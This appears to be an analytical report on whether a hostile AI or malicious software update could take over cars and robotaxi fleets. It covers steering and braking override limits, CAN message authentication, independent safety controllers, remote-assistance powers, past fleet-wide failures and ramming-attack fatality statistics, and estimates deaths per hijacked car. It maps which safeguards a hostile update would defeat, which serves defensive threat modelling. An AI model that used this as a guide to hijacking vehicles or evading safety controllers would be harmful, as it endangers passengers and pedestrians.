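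In most cars, the steering wheel turns a solid column that moves the front wheels. An electric motor makes turning easier, and driver assistance uses the same motor to keep the car in its lane. The motor is strong enough to turn the wheels of a parked car, so whether a driver could overpower it depends on how much force the steering's control unit lets it apply. UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering, requires that a driver be able to override lane-keeping with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The United States does not apply this regulation.

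The regulation also caps sideways acceleration during lane-keeping at 3 metres per second squared. This prevents a violent swerve but relies on the driver to correct a gentler one. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At the maximum acceleration, it would cross the line after √(2 × 0.8 / 3), or about 0.7 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel could feel the turn and resist it, but one looking at a phone probably could not react in time.

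Steer-by-wire vehicles can work without a steering column because a sensor reads the steering wheel's position and software directs motors that turn the road wheels. The Infiniti Q50, an early example from 2013, kept a column and a clutch that reconnected it if the electronics failed. Tesla's Cybertruck has no column and relies on duplicate motors and power supplies instead. These protect against a broken part, but the driver cannot physically resist software that steers the wrong way.

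Most gear selectors and parking brakes are now electric switches. The control unit normally prevents a shift into park or reverse at speed. In many cars, a driver can make an emergency stop by holding the parking-brake switch, but this also depends on software. In older cars with a hand lever and cable, a computer cannot disable the parking brake.

| Function | Ordinary car | Car with driver assistance | Car with steer-by-wire | Robotaxi |
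|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Software sets the power the driver requests | Software can also speed up by itself | As with driver assistance | Software decides |
| Braking | Physical pedal; software can add or briefly release braking | Software can brake to a stop; pedal still works | Often an electronic pedal with a fluid backup | Software decides; some models have no pedal |
| Steering | Driver steers; motor helps | Motor can steer within limits | Software turns the wheels, normally as the driver asks | Software decides; some models have no steering wheel |
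| Gear and parking brake | Lever or switch | Usually a switch | Switch | Software decides |
| Override on board | Driver, by force | Driver, by force | Driver, by braking; steering only if the software obeys | Passenger, usually by requesting a stop |

### Barriers between the modem and the brakes

An intruder who has taken over a car's modem or entertainment system still has to get commands to the control units that move the car. The gateway between them is the first obstacle, but it does not block harmful commands sent as an approved type of message, or commands from a computer already on the control units' side.

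Messages on CAN, the most common type of in-car network, carry no proof of who sent them. Newer cars add message authentication. The sender calculates a short code from the message, a counter and a secret key, and the receiving unit ignores any message with the wrong code. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a genuine message and replaying it later. With a 24-bit code, a random guess has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right. But the code proves only which computer sent the message. If the driver-assistance computer runs hostile software, its commands to the brakes carry valid codes, just as the altered SolarWinds files carried a valid signature.

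The receiving unit can also reject commands that are out of range. A steering unit may ignore a sudden, large change of angle, and may accept commands from the parking assistant only at low speed. Regulation 79 restricts automatic parking to about 10 kilometres an hour. Such limits are probably the main reason researchers have gained so little control over steering when remotely hacking moving cars.

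Automatic emergency braking uses a camera or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not. A 2024 US rule set a September 2029 deadline for new cars to do this for both vehicles and pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark. In most cars the system gives way to a driver who accelerates or steers firmly, since the maker assumes the driver has seen something the sensors missed. Carmakers designed it to help inattentive drivers, not to overrule a hostile computer that is driving the car.

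### Which safeguards survive a hostile update

All these barriers would slow an intruder who can only send messages, but one who can install new software may be able to change them, because the gateway's list, the steering limits and the emergency braking are usually software too.

A robotaxi can have a second computer, a safety controller, that brakes if the car is about to hit a person. This controller isn't truly independent if it gets its software from the same servers as the main computer, under the same signing key, because one malicious update could take over the main computer and disable the controller. An independent controller has no connection to the modem, and a technician has to plug in a device to change its software. The same update could still make that car drive at a crowd, but the controller would brake.

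Blocking updates to the controller is necessary but not sufficient. The controller also needs its own sensors, or a direct feed from shared ones, so that the main computer cannot send it false data showing an empty road. It needs a connection to the brakes that the main computer cannot cut, and its commands must override the main computer's when the two conflict. As a result, the car will sometimes stop for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag.

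The usual objection to such a controller is that the maker cannot fix its flaws remotely. This is a serious problem for a company with a million private cars, which would have to call them all to a workshop. Robotaxis already return to a depot to charge, so technicians could update them there. If each car took a technician 15 minutes, updating 4,000 cars would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. A simple controller should also need few updates. Robotaxi operators, whose cars are the easiest to command, could therefore adopt this protection most easily.

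Limits set in an operator's routing software are at the opposite extreme. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that in November Waymo "temporarily restricted freeway operations". The cars now keep to slower roads but can physically go as fast as before, and anyone who controlled the routing could send them back onto the freeway.

### Backup computers in robotaxis

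A robotaxi has no driver to take over when something breaks, so makers duplicate important parts. In its public safety reports, Waymo lists a second computer that can stop the car, and backup steering, brakes and power. It also lists a separate collision-avoidance system that monitors the road immediately ahead and behind. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a similar system that runs alongside its main driving software.

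These backups are good protection against random failures. Suppose each of two computers fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers adjust this figure for the share of failures that have a common cause, such as a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. If that share is just 5%, both computers fail about once in 200,000 hours, which is 500 times as often. For a malicious update that goes to both, the share is 100%, and the second computer adds nothing. (The failure rates are invented.)

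A backup that is identical to the main system can fail for the same reason. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation computers running the same software, and both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because neither could handle the same large number. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Using different code for the backup helps, though less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million tests on each. Different versions failed on the same tests far more often than would happen by chance, because their programmers had found the same parts difficult. Two versions written by the same AI model might share even more mistakes, and a hostile model could put the same hidden function in both.

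Outsiders cannot tell how much the backup systems in today's robotaxis differ from the primary ones. Waymo wrote to the US Senate in February 2026 that its driving system has "redundant compute, sensors, and software", but did not say whether the primary and backup computers share code, suppliers or an update channel. Six other companies answered the same inquiry without giving this information. The companies may have good security reasons for keeping the details private, but the public has to trust their descriptions.

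Independent checks of these systems mostly concern procedures. Aurora (2026), a maker of driverless trucks, answered the Senate inquiry by pointing to an industry guideline for remote assistance that it had helped to write. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against that guideline. Its auditors spent several days at a site, reviewed training and cybersecurity, and confirmed that staff advise the cars but do not drive them. Waymo itself tests whether the car rejects unsafe advice with each software release. Tesla's security framework is certified under ISO 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, which also covers how a company manages risk. None of these checks shows that a backup would stop a car whose main software had turned hostile.

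### Staff who advise the car

Waymo says its remote staff do not drive its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for a fleet that then had 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a question, an agent answers it or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo (2024) wrote that the car resolves most such situations without help. This staffing ratio works only while few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco gave hundreds of Waymo cars reason to request help at the same time.

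Waymo has one tool that lets its agents do more than advise a car. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. The company told the Senate that nobody had used the tool outside training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to Waymo's wording that the car is always "in charge" of driving. He points out that the car could be in charge while a person still does part of the driving.

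An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 supports him. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and its software prompted an agent to say whether the bus had active signals. Because the agent wrongly answered "No", the software drove the car past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

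*Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the Senate inquiry, cites this incident as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice, and the criticism is fair. The report also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. But the NTSB says this agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake probably had nothing to do with working overseas.

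A car can reject a path if its sensors detect somebody in the way, but the case suggests that it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it has requested help with a question its software could not resolve. If Waymo's description is right, an intruder in the remote assistance system could mislead cars into breaking traffic rules, and some of those violations could be dangerous, but the intruder could not order a car to hit a pedestrian it had detected.

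Markey's office also complains that every company refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo has since disclosed part of this in California filings, which show that staff help a stopped car about once every 200 miles.

### Staff who drive the car

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive its cars, which it described in a letter to Senator Markey as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The operator can take over only when the car is at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Staff can also change the destination, move the car a short distance, unlock the doors and restart its systems.

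The speed cap matters because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 10 miles an hour, a car has one ninth of the energy it has at 30. But Tesla wrote that its driving software grants the operator access, so the same software probably enforces the cap. If so, a malicious update could raise it.

Tesla's crash reports give some evidence of how remote control works in practice. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by Electrek, lists collisions with a parked car, a rubbish container, a tree stump, a fence and a construction barrier. It gives four speeds, from 0.4 to 9 miles an hour, all under the speed cap. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the two fastest crashes, into the fence and the barrier.

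These crashes caused little harm, but they suggest that a robotaxi will not always block a dangerous command. In each case a remote operator drove the car into a fixed object, and the car's software did not prevent it. Collision avoidance may have been inactive during remote driving, or may have failed to recognise the obstacle. The person on board did not prevent the crash either, possibly because there was too little time.

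Connection delay makes remote driving difficult at higher speeds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds in each direction, so sending a picture from the car and getting a command back would take about 300 milliseconds. In that time a car travels about 8 metres at 60 miles an hour, and a little over one metre at 10 miles an hour. A hostile AI on a distant server would face the same delay as a human operator, but hostile software inside the car would not.

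Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox all told the senator that their staff cannot drive their vehicles remotely. Aurora added that outsiders cannot do so either, but this is true only as long as the truck runs the software Aurora intended. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes reports that staff at Baidu's Apollo Go and at WeRide can drive cars remotely. Waymo also implied in its letter that some Chinese companies allow this, though Waymo is a competitor and did not name them.

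| Operator | What remote staff can do | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car at 2 mph in rare cases | The company, partly audited |
| Tesla | Change the path or destination; drive at up to 10 mph | The company; crash reports fit it |
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Zoox | Advise only | The companies |
| Nuro | Give limited input that the car can override | The company |
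| Apollo Go, WeRide | Drive the car | Changing Lanes |

Breaking into the remote assistance system of a company in the last row might give an attacker more direct control of a vehicle's motion than breaking into Waymo's. The difference would depend on the speed limits those companies set, which they do not appear to have published.

### Vehicles without a wheel or pedals

Waymo's current cars normally drive with no one in the driver's seat but still have a steering wheel and pedals, while Tesla's Cybercab has neither. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab launch catches NHTSA's attention who wants to know more* (2026) reports that the Cybercab entered service in Austin on 3 September, with 45 vehicles on the state's records.

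A passenger in a hijacked Cybercab could not brake or steer. A stop button might help, but hostile software could ignore it if the button only sends a request to the driving software. In 2017 Musk promised a button that no software could overrule. It is unclear whether the Cybercab has one.

NHTSA opened an inquiry at the Cybercab's launch into how Tesla had certified the vehicle. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency wants to know whether Tesla did so by treating some safety standards as inapplicable. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company answered all 21 of the agency's questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information.

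The outcome could affect how many such vehicles are made. SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026) says a maker can otherwise seek an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's own certification, if it stands, avoids that limit. There is no new law yet, despite the headline, but in June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles, which would remove the obstacle for every maker.

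Removing the pedals has a safety benefit in normal use, since a passenger cannot knock the car off course by accident or for fun. A button wired directly to the brakes could provide most of the protection against hijacking that a pedal does. It would protect pedestrians as well as the passenger, but only when someone is on board to press it.

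## When robotaxi fleets fail together

Robotaxi fleets have already failed together by accident, when lost connections, a power cut or errors in shared software affected many of one company's cars. In the largest failures, the cars stood still in traffic, causing jams and some rear-end collisions and delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

These accidents are good evidence of how widely a shared fault spreads and how long a company takes to respond, but much weaker evidence of what the cars would do if someone ordered them to drive at people.

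| Incident | Trigger | Cars | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2022 (Cruise) | Lost contact with a server | Nearly 60 | About 90 minutes | Staff moved cars by hand |
| San Francisco, August 2023 (Cruise) | Overloaded mobile network, according to Cruise | About 10 | About 15 minutes | Connection returned |
| Phoenix, December 2023 (Waymo) | A truck on tow at an odd angle | 2 | Minutes apart | New software for 444 cars |
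| San Francisco, December 2025 (Waymo) | Power cut, then too many requests for help | Up to 829 | Several hours | Service suspended until the next day; new software |
| Wuhan, March 2026 (Apollo Go) | Probably a lost link to the servers | About 100 | Up to two hours | Service suspended for months |
| Several US cities, from April 2026 (Waymo) | Flooded roads | 3,791 with the fault; few entered water | Recurring | Same-day restrictions, then pauses |
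| US freeways, 2026 (Waymo) | Closed lanes and construction zones | 3,871 with the fault; few entered them | Recurring | Recalls; no freeway driving |

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

### Cars that lost their connection

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned and later closed, had the first well-known cases of many robotaxis failing at once. According to Wired, which saw internal messages, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped across San Francisco on the night of 28 June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. Cruise said that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, which would mean that thousands of people using their phones stopped part of the fleet by accident.

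A larger failure followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of main roads. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). The Standard reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, while a July column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) mentions hundreds, but that number comes from social media.

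The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating. The 凤凰网 column states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered their minimal risk condition, but it cites no official finding. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought either a communication fault or a software flaw could be responsible. A lost link seems more likely. Passengers said the app still showed their trips as normal, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), so the servers may not have registered that the cars had stopped.

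It is harder to explain why only about 100 cars stopped. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the fleet at only "hundreds" in more than a dozen cities. The larger number fits better with the distance the company's cars drove later in the year, which suggests a national fleet of at least 1,300. If Wuhan had 1,000 cars, roughly one in ten stopped in traffic. The others may have been parked, or connected through equipment that still worked. Baidu has not published the data that would settle this.

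The police statement that nobody was hurt is consistent with reports of crashes. Internet Info Agency and the 凤凰网 column both describe rear-end collisions behind the stopped cars, and The Next Web (2026) describes a video that appears to show a collision on a highway. Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. They could open the doors, but traffic was passing close by, and the emergency button did not get them help.

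Most of the Wuhan service's cars were still in car parks under covers on 9 July, according to the 凤凰网 column, so TechNode's report on 2 April that the service was gradually resuming was premature at best. Bloomberg's sources also said that China had stopped issuing new permits for self-driving cars. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The claim was probably true, because San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that robotaxi authorisations were back in force by 23 July after a suspension of several months.

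On 16 June, China also finished drafting a mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems. It would require cars to handle the situation by themselves when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This should prevent many jams like Wuhan's. It would also remove a crude way to stop a hijacked fleet, because the operator could no longer count on the cars stopping where they are when it cuts the connection.

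### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

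Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. It detected the first dark traffic lights around noon, and its cars had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above the usual level. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

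The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. The 829 cars stopped about twice each on average. Some of those stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam. Even if all of them had happened at dark traffic lights, the cars would have stopped fewer than once for every four crossings. SFCTA's other main number, 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve, is consistent with Waymo's filing, since 4% of 1,593 stops is about 64.

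Most of the cars' decisions were therefore correct, but the fleet still blocked streets. This can happen when requests for help arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 19 requests a minute, they keep up. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after 55 minutes 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 14 minutes to get an answer. The waiting cars also hold up other traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures of the blackout. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a badly managed queue could make the delays spiral.

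The same overload made it harder for the city to get the cars moved. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Besides the delayed ambulance, Waymo cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says even the mayor could not reach the company at first. Waymo suspended the service after he demanded it.

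Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars. The timeline supports him, because Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. It had known that traffic lights were out for about five hours before the requests surged, and it had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

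Waymo has since added an alarm for a sudden rise in such requests and a way to tell the cars that a district has no power. These changes should help in another blackout, but Smith raises the possibility that the mobile network could fail too. They would be less useful then, because a car without a connection cannot request confirmation. A traffic jam can also disable a fleet without any software fault. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars whose batteries ran flat in a jam in July.

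### Why stopping is weak evidence

Many robotaxis have failed by stopping. For accidental failures, it is therefore roughly right to say that they fail safely, although Smith questions whether a stop in a traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition at all. These failures do not show that the cars would also stop if an attacker ordered them to do harm.

Suppose the cars in one robotaxi fleet have an independent safety controller and the cars in another do not. Both fleets are programmed to stop when they lose their connection, so watching these failures, however many there are, would not show which fleet has the controller. To find out, the operator would have to run hostile software on a test car and see whether the controller stopped it.

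In San Francisco, Waymo took about 55 minutes after the surge in requests to suspend its service, while its cars were still responding to its commands. It could then instruct them to pull over and park, and bring them back to the depots in waves. An operator that had lost control of its servers could do neither, and might need longer to work out what was happening.

### Faults that kept cars moving

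Some shared faults have made robotaxis drive where they should have stopped. In Phoenix in December 2023, for example, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The damage was minor, but Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars.

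Two copies of one program facing the same scene are much more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues described this danger in 2018, using the example of identical robots receiving the same misleading input. But a misleading scene on one street affects only the cars that pass it, and the second collision in Phoenix happened only because another Waymo car met the same unusual truck.

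Other faults showed up in one car first. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley at low speed, and the company recalled 672 cars. In January 2026 another Waymo car in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks, and the passenger got out. That incident involved only one car, so it isn't evidence of a correlated failure, even if other cars had the same weakness.

A 2026 recall covered 3,791 Waymo cars, nearly nine times as many as the first recall. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* describes how, on 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit but did not stop, and the water swept it into a creek. Regulators estimated that all the recalled cars had the fault, but it mattered only when a car came to a flooded road, so they did not all drive into water. A hostile update could act everywhere at the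 same time, whereas an accidental fault usually depends on local conditions like this.

Waymo's response shows how fast it can change what its cars do. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), it tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident, and all the affected cars had an interim update by then. By contrast, corrected driving software did not reach every car until 12 January 2024, about a month after the Phoenix collisions with the pickup. The difference is understandable, since a restriction on where cars can go needs less testing than new driving software.

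The quick fix did not solve the problem. In May, Waymo suspended its service in six cities after cars drove onto flooded roads, including one in Atlanta that stood in water almost up to its headlights (Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026)). On 18 November it paused the service in San Francisco when cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Some cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through the water, whereas the San Antonio car had driven too far into it.

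Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones has been just as persistent. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Several such cases occurred in San Francisco and Phoenix, and ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every car in the June recall had the fault. Waymo had itself paused freeway driving in May, and its cars returned to freeways in late July. In November California banned them from its freeways, calling their driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide for the second time that year, as Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

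That month a Waymo car also tried to pass police who were slowing all lanes of a freeway so that someone could clear debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports another recall on 20 November, over how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan doubts that the car at the roadblock would have done much damage, because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. This is plausible. In all these cases the software misjudged where it could drive, but it was still programmed to avoid collisions, which hostile software might not be.

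### False bookings

On 1 September 2022, somebody deliberately sent dozens of taxis to the same part of Moscow by placing false orders through the Russian service Yandex Taxi. The company said the resulting jam lasted about 40 minutes. The taxis had human drivers, who followed the app's instructions much as a robotaxi would.

In 2025, the engineer Riley Walz organised a prank on robotaxis in San Francisco. He said that about 50 people went to a long dead-end street and each ordered a Waymo. The cars waited for passengers who never got in, then left after about ten minutes. By his account, Waymo then refused bookings near the street until the next morning.

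These two cases resemble a hostile command more closely than the blackout does, because somebody deliberately misused an order the vehicles were built to accept. They caused only congestion, because a booking sets a car's destination, not how it drives. An intruder in an operator's backend might be able to send far more cars to one place than 50 pranksters could, and could also lift any block the company placed on the area.

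## Vehicle-ramming attacks as a measure of lethality

In a vehicle-ramming attack, a driver deliberately drives into people. The several hundred such attacks that researchers have counted are the best evidence of how many people a car kills when used as a weapon. The worldwide average is 1.8 deaths per attack, but a few very deadly attacks account for much of that average. In the United States, most attacks killed nobody.

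A hijacked car would probably kill far fewer people on average than a determined human driver does. A reasonable middle estimate is one death per 20 cars that a hostile AI can drive. This estimate is very uncertain, and defensible assumptions give a range from about one death per 300 cars to two deaths per three cars.

### What the datasets count

The broadest recent count comes from the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University in California. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) lists 270 attacks worldwide between January 2013 and July 2025, with 480 deaths and 2,757 injuries. It includes any ramming meant to terrorise the general public, planned or spontaneous, whatever the driver's motive. It excludes attacks on people the driver knew, on government staff or buildings, and on other vehicles, which are mostly road rage. An earlier study, *Smashing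 Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019), goes back to 1963.

Other researchers use narrower rules. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database includes only attacks with a political, economic, religious or social goal, but it counts attacks on soldiers and police. Valiño, Castro-Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities in Motor Vehicle*, wanted to help hospitals estimate how many patients to expect. They found 405 records in three sources and kept 46 incidents after removing duplicates, cases with missing data, attacks in which the driver also used another weapon, and attacks with fewer than five people dead or injured. *Patterns in vehicle-ramming attacks* (2022) examines every ramming in the Israeli military's trauma registry over five years.

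| Dataset | Period | Attacks | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025 | 2013 to July 2025 | 270 | 480 | 2,757 | 1.8 |
| Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019 | 1963 to September 2019 | 184 | 481 | | 2.6 |
| Global Terrorism Database, without the September 11 attacks | 1970 to 2019 | 257 | 808 | 1,715 | 3.1 |
| Valiño and colleagues | 2000 to 2021 | 46 | 206 | 1,430 | 4.5 |
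| Israeli military registry | 2015 to 2019 | 36 | 10 before reaching hospital | 103 | 0.3 |

The datasets overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together. Their averages differ by a factor of 15, largely because they exclude different cases. The average of 4.5 covers only attacks that injured or killed at least five people. The Israeli average of 0.3 comes from a registry that includes minor attacks but may miss people who died later in hospital.

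### A few attacks hold much of the total

The 2016 Nice attack killed 86 people, 18% of all the deaths in the 2025 count. Without it, the worldwide average falls from 1.8 deaths per attack to 1.5. France's average falls from 7.3 to 0.2, because the other 11 attacks there killed two people in total.

Seven attacks (Nice, Zhuhai, New Orleans, Barcelona, Berlin in 2016, Vancouver and Toronto) killed 182 people, which is 38% of the deaths from less than 3% of the attacks. Jenkins and Butterworth find that in the richer countries, including Nice and Berlin changes the trend in deaths from a slight rise to a fall.

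The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical attack. Jenkins and Butterworth do not give a median or the share of attacks without deaths, but their totals are enough to show that the median for the United States is zero. The country had 85 attacks and 56 deaths. Two attacks, in New Orleans and New York, account for 22 of those deaths, which leaves 34 for the other 83 attacks. Even if each of the 34 people died in a different attack, at least 49 attacks, or 58% of the American total, killed nobody.

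| Country | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack | Attacks that killed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85 | 56 | 0.7 | At least 58% |
| Israel and the Palestinian Territories | 70 | 27 | 0.4 | At least 61% |
| China | 20 | 163 | 8.2 | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 17 | 1.2 | Unknown |
| France | 12 | 88 | 7.3 | At least 75% |
| Germany | 12 | 32 | 2.7 | Unknown |
| World | 270 | 480 | 1.8 | At least 41% |

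The shares in the last column are minimums calculated from the totals, and the true shares are probably higher. Similar arithmetic shows that the worldwide median is zero or one.

The Israeli registry study reports a median of one death per attack, which probably covers only the attacks in which somebody died. Only ten people died before reaching hospital in the study's 36 attacks, so at least 26 attacks had no such death. The median for all casualties, dead or injured, is three.

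### Recent attacks

Death tolls for recent attacks differ between sources, often because a news report gives an early count. WTOP News' *A look at vehicle-ramming cases worldwide in recent history* (2026) gives at least 15 dead in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, while Jenkins and Butterworth count 14. The higher number probably includes the attacker, whom police killed. For the December 2024 attack in Magdeburg, Germany, WTOP News gives at least five dead, and the later academic count is six.

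The deadliest recent case was in Zhuhai, in southern China, where a driver killed 35 people in November 2024. It was one of 27 attacks worldwide in a nine-month period, an unusually high number, which together killed 76 people. Six attacks accounted for 70 of those deaths: Zhuhai, New Orleans, Magdeburg, Vancouver (11 dead), and Munich and Mannheim (two each). The other 21 attacks killed six people, so at least 15 of the 27 killed nobody.

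Three cases in 2026 had much lower reported tolls than Zhuhai. A driver killed two people in Leipzig in May. In July a van drove into a crowd near a festival in Berlin, and *One killed as van drives into crowd at Berlin festival* (The National, 2026) gave a first-day count of one death and at least 17 injuries. *2 killed, 10 injured when driver deliberately plows into pedestrians in northern France* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reported that a driver in Caen killed two people and injured about ten in August. There may have been other attacks in 2026 that international media did not cover.

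### How news coverage distorts the average

Researchers find most attacks through news reports, which are more likely to cover those with many victims. The first version of the Mineta dataset, from 2018, had 78 attacks with an average of 3.6 deaths per attack. When Jenkins and Butterworth searched harder for the 2019 study and added newer cases, the number of attacks rose to 184 and the average fell to 2.6. Most of the fall came from finding attacks with few deaths.

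The change was greatest for China. The first version had only three Chinese attacks, with an average of 17.3 deaths, and the second had 28, with an average of 6.7. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the 2019 study warns that reports of minor attacks in China are incomplete. If so, the worldwide average is also too high, since a third of the deaths in the 2025 count were in China.

The American average leaves out a large group of much less deadly cases. Jenkins and Butterworth examined 52 incidents in which American drivers drove into demonstrators during the protests of summer 2020, and judged 19 clearly malicious and another 16 possibly so. They excluded these incidents from the dataset because nearly all the drivers were trying to intimidate people, not kill them, and drove slowly. The only certain killing was a shooting, and one other death may have been an accident. Adding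 the 35 malicious or possibly malicious incidents would lower the American average from 0.7 deaths per attack to just under 0.5.

### Why a hijacked car is not a ramming attack

The largest difference is that every driver in these datasets had already found people to hit. The datasets leave out drivers who set out to hit someone but crashed before reaching anyone, because nobody would record such a crash as a ramming. A hijacked fleet would consist mostly of passenger cars, wherever they were when the attacker took control. Many would be parked, in a depot, on an empty road or stuck in traffic.

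Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, which could prevent or weaken an impact unless the attacker's software had disabled it. Some attackers in the Mineta data also shot or stabbed people, so vehicles did not cause all the deaths.

The use of cars instead of trucks does not alone justify lowering the estimate. Nearly half of the incidents that Valiño and colleagues studied involved cars, and they found no statistically significant link between a vehicle's weight and the number of casualties. This evidence is weak, since only eight of the 46 vehicles were heavy trucks, but it does not support a large reduction.

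A hijacked car could be deadlier than one driven by a human attacker if many were hijacked at once. Valiño and colleagues point out that more of the injured die when there are too many casualties for the available emergency care, and an attack by many cars would strain a city's ambulances and hospitals far more than a single ramming does.

A hostile AI would also not share a human driver's fear of being killed. About 27% of the attackers in the full Mineta database, which goes back to 1964, died. Jenkins and Butterworth think this risk may help explain why rammings have not multiplied as airline hijackings did around 1970, when hijackers at first ran little risk. The rarity of rammings is therefore no reason to think an AI would refrain from them, though this argument concerns how many people attempt attacks, not how many die in each one.

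### How many of the people hit would die

The share of victims (people killed or injured) who die varies less between datasets than the number of deaths per attack. It is 15% in the 2025 Mineta count, 12% for the American attacks alone, 13% in the incidents that Valiño and colleagues collected, and at least 9% in the Israeli registry. Germany is an exception at 5%, with 32 people killed and 623 injured.

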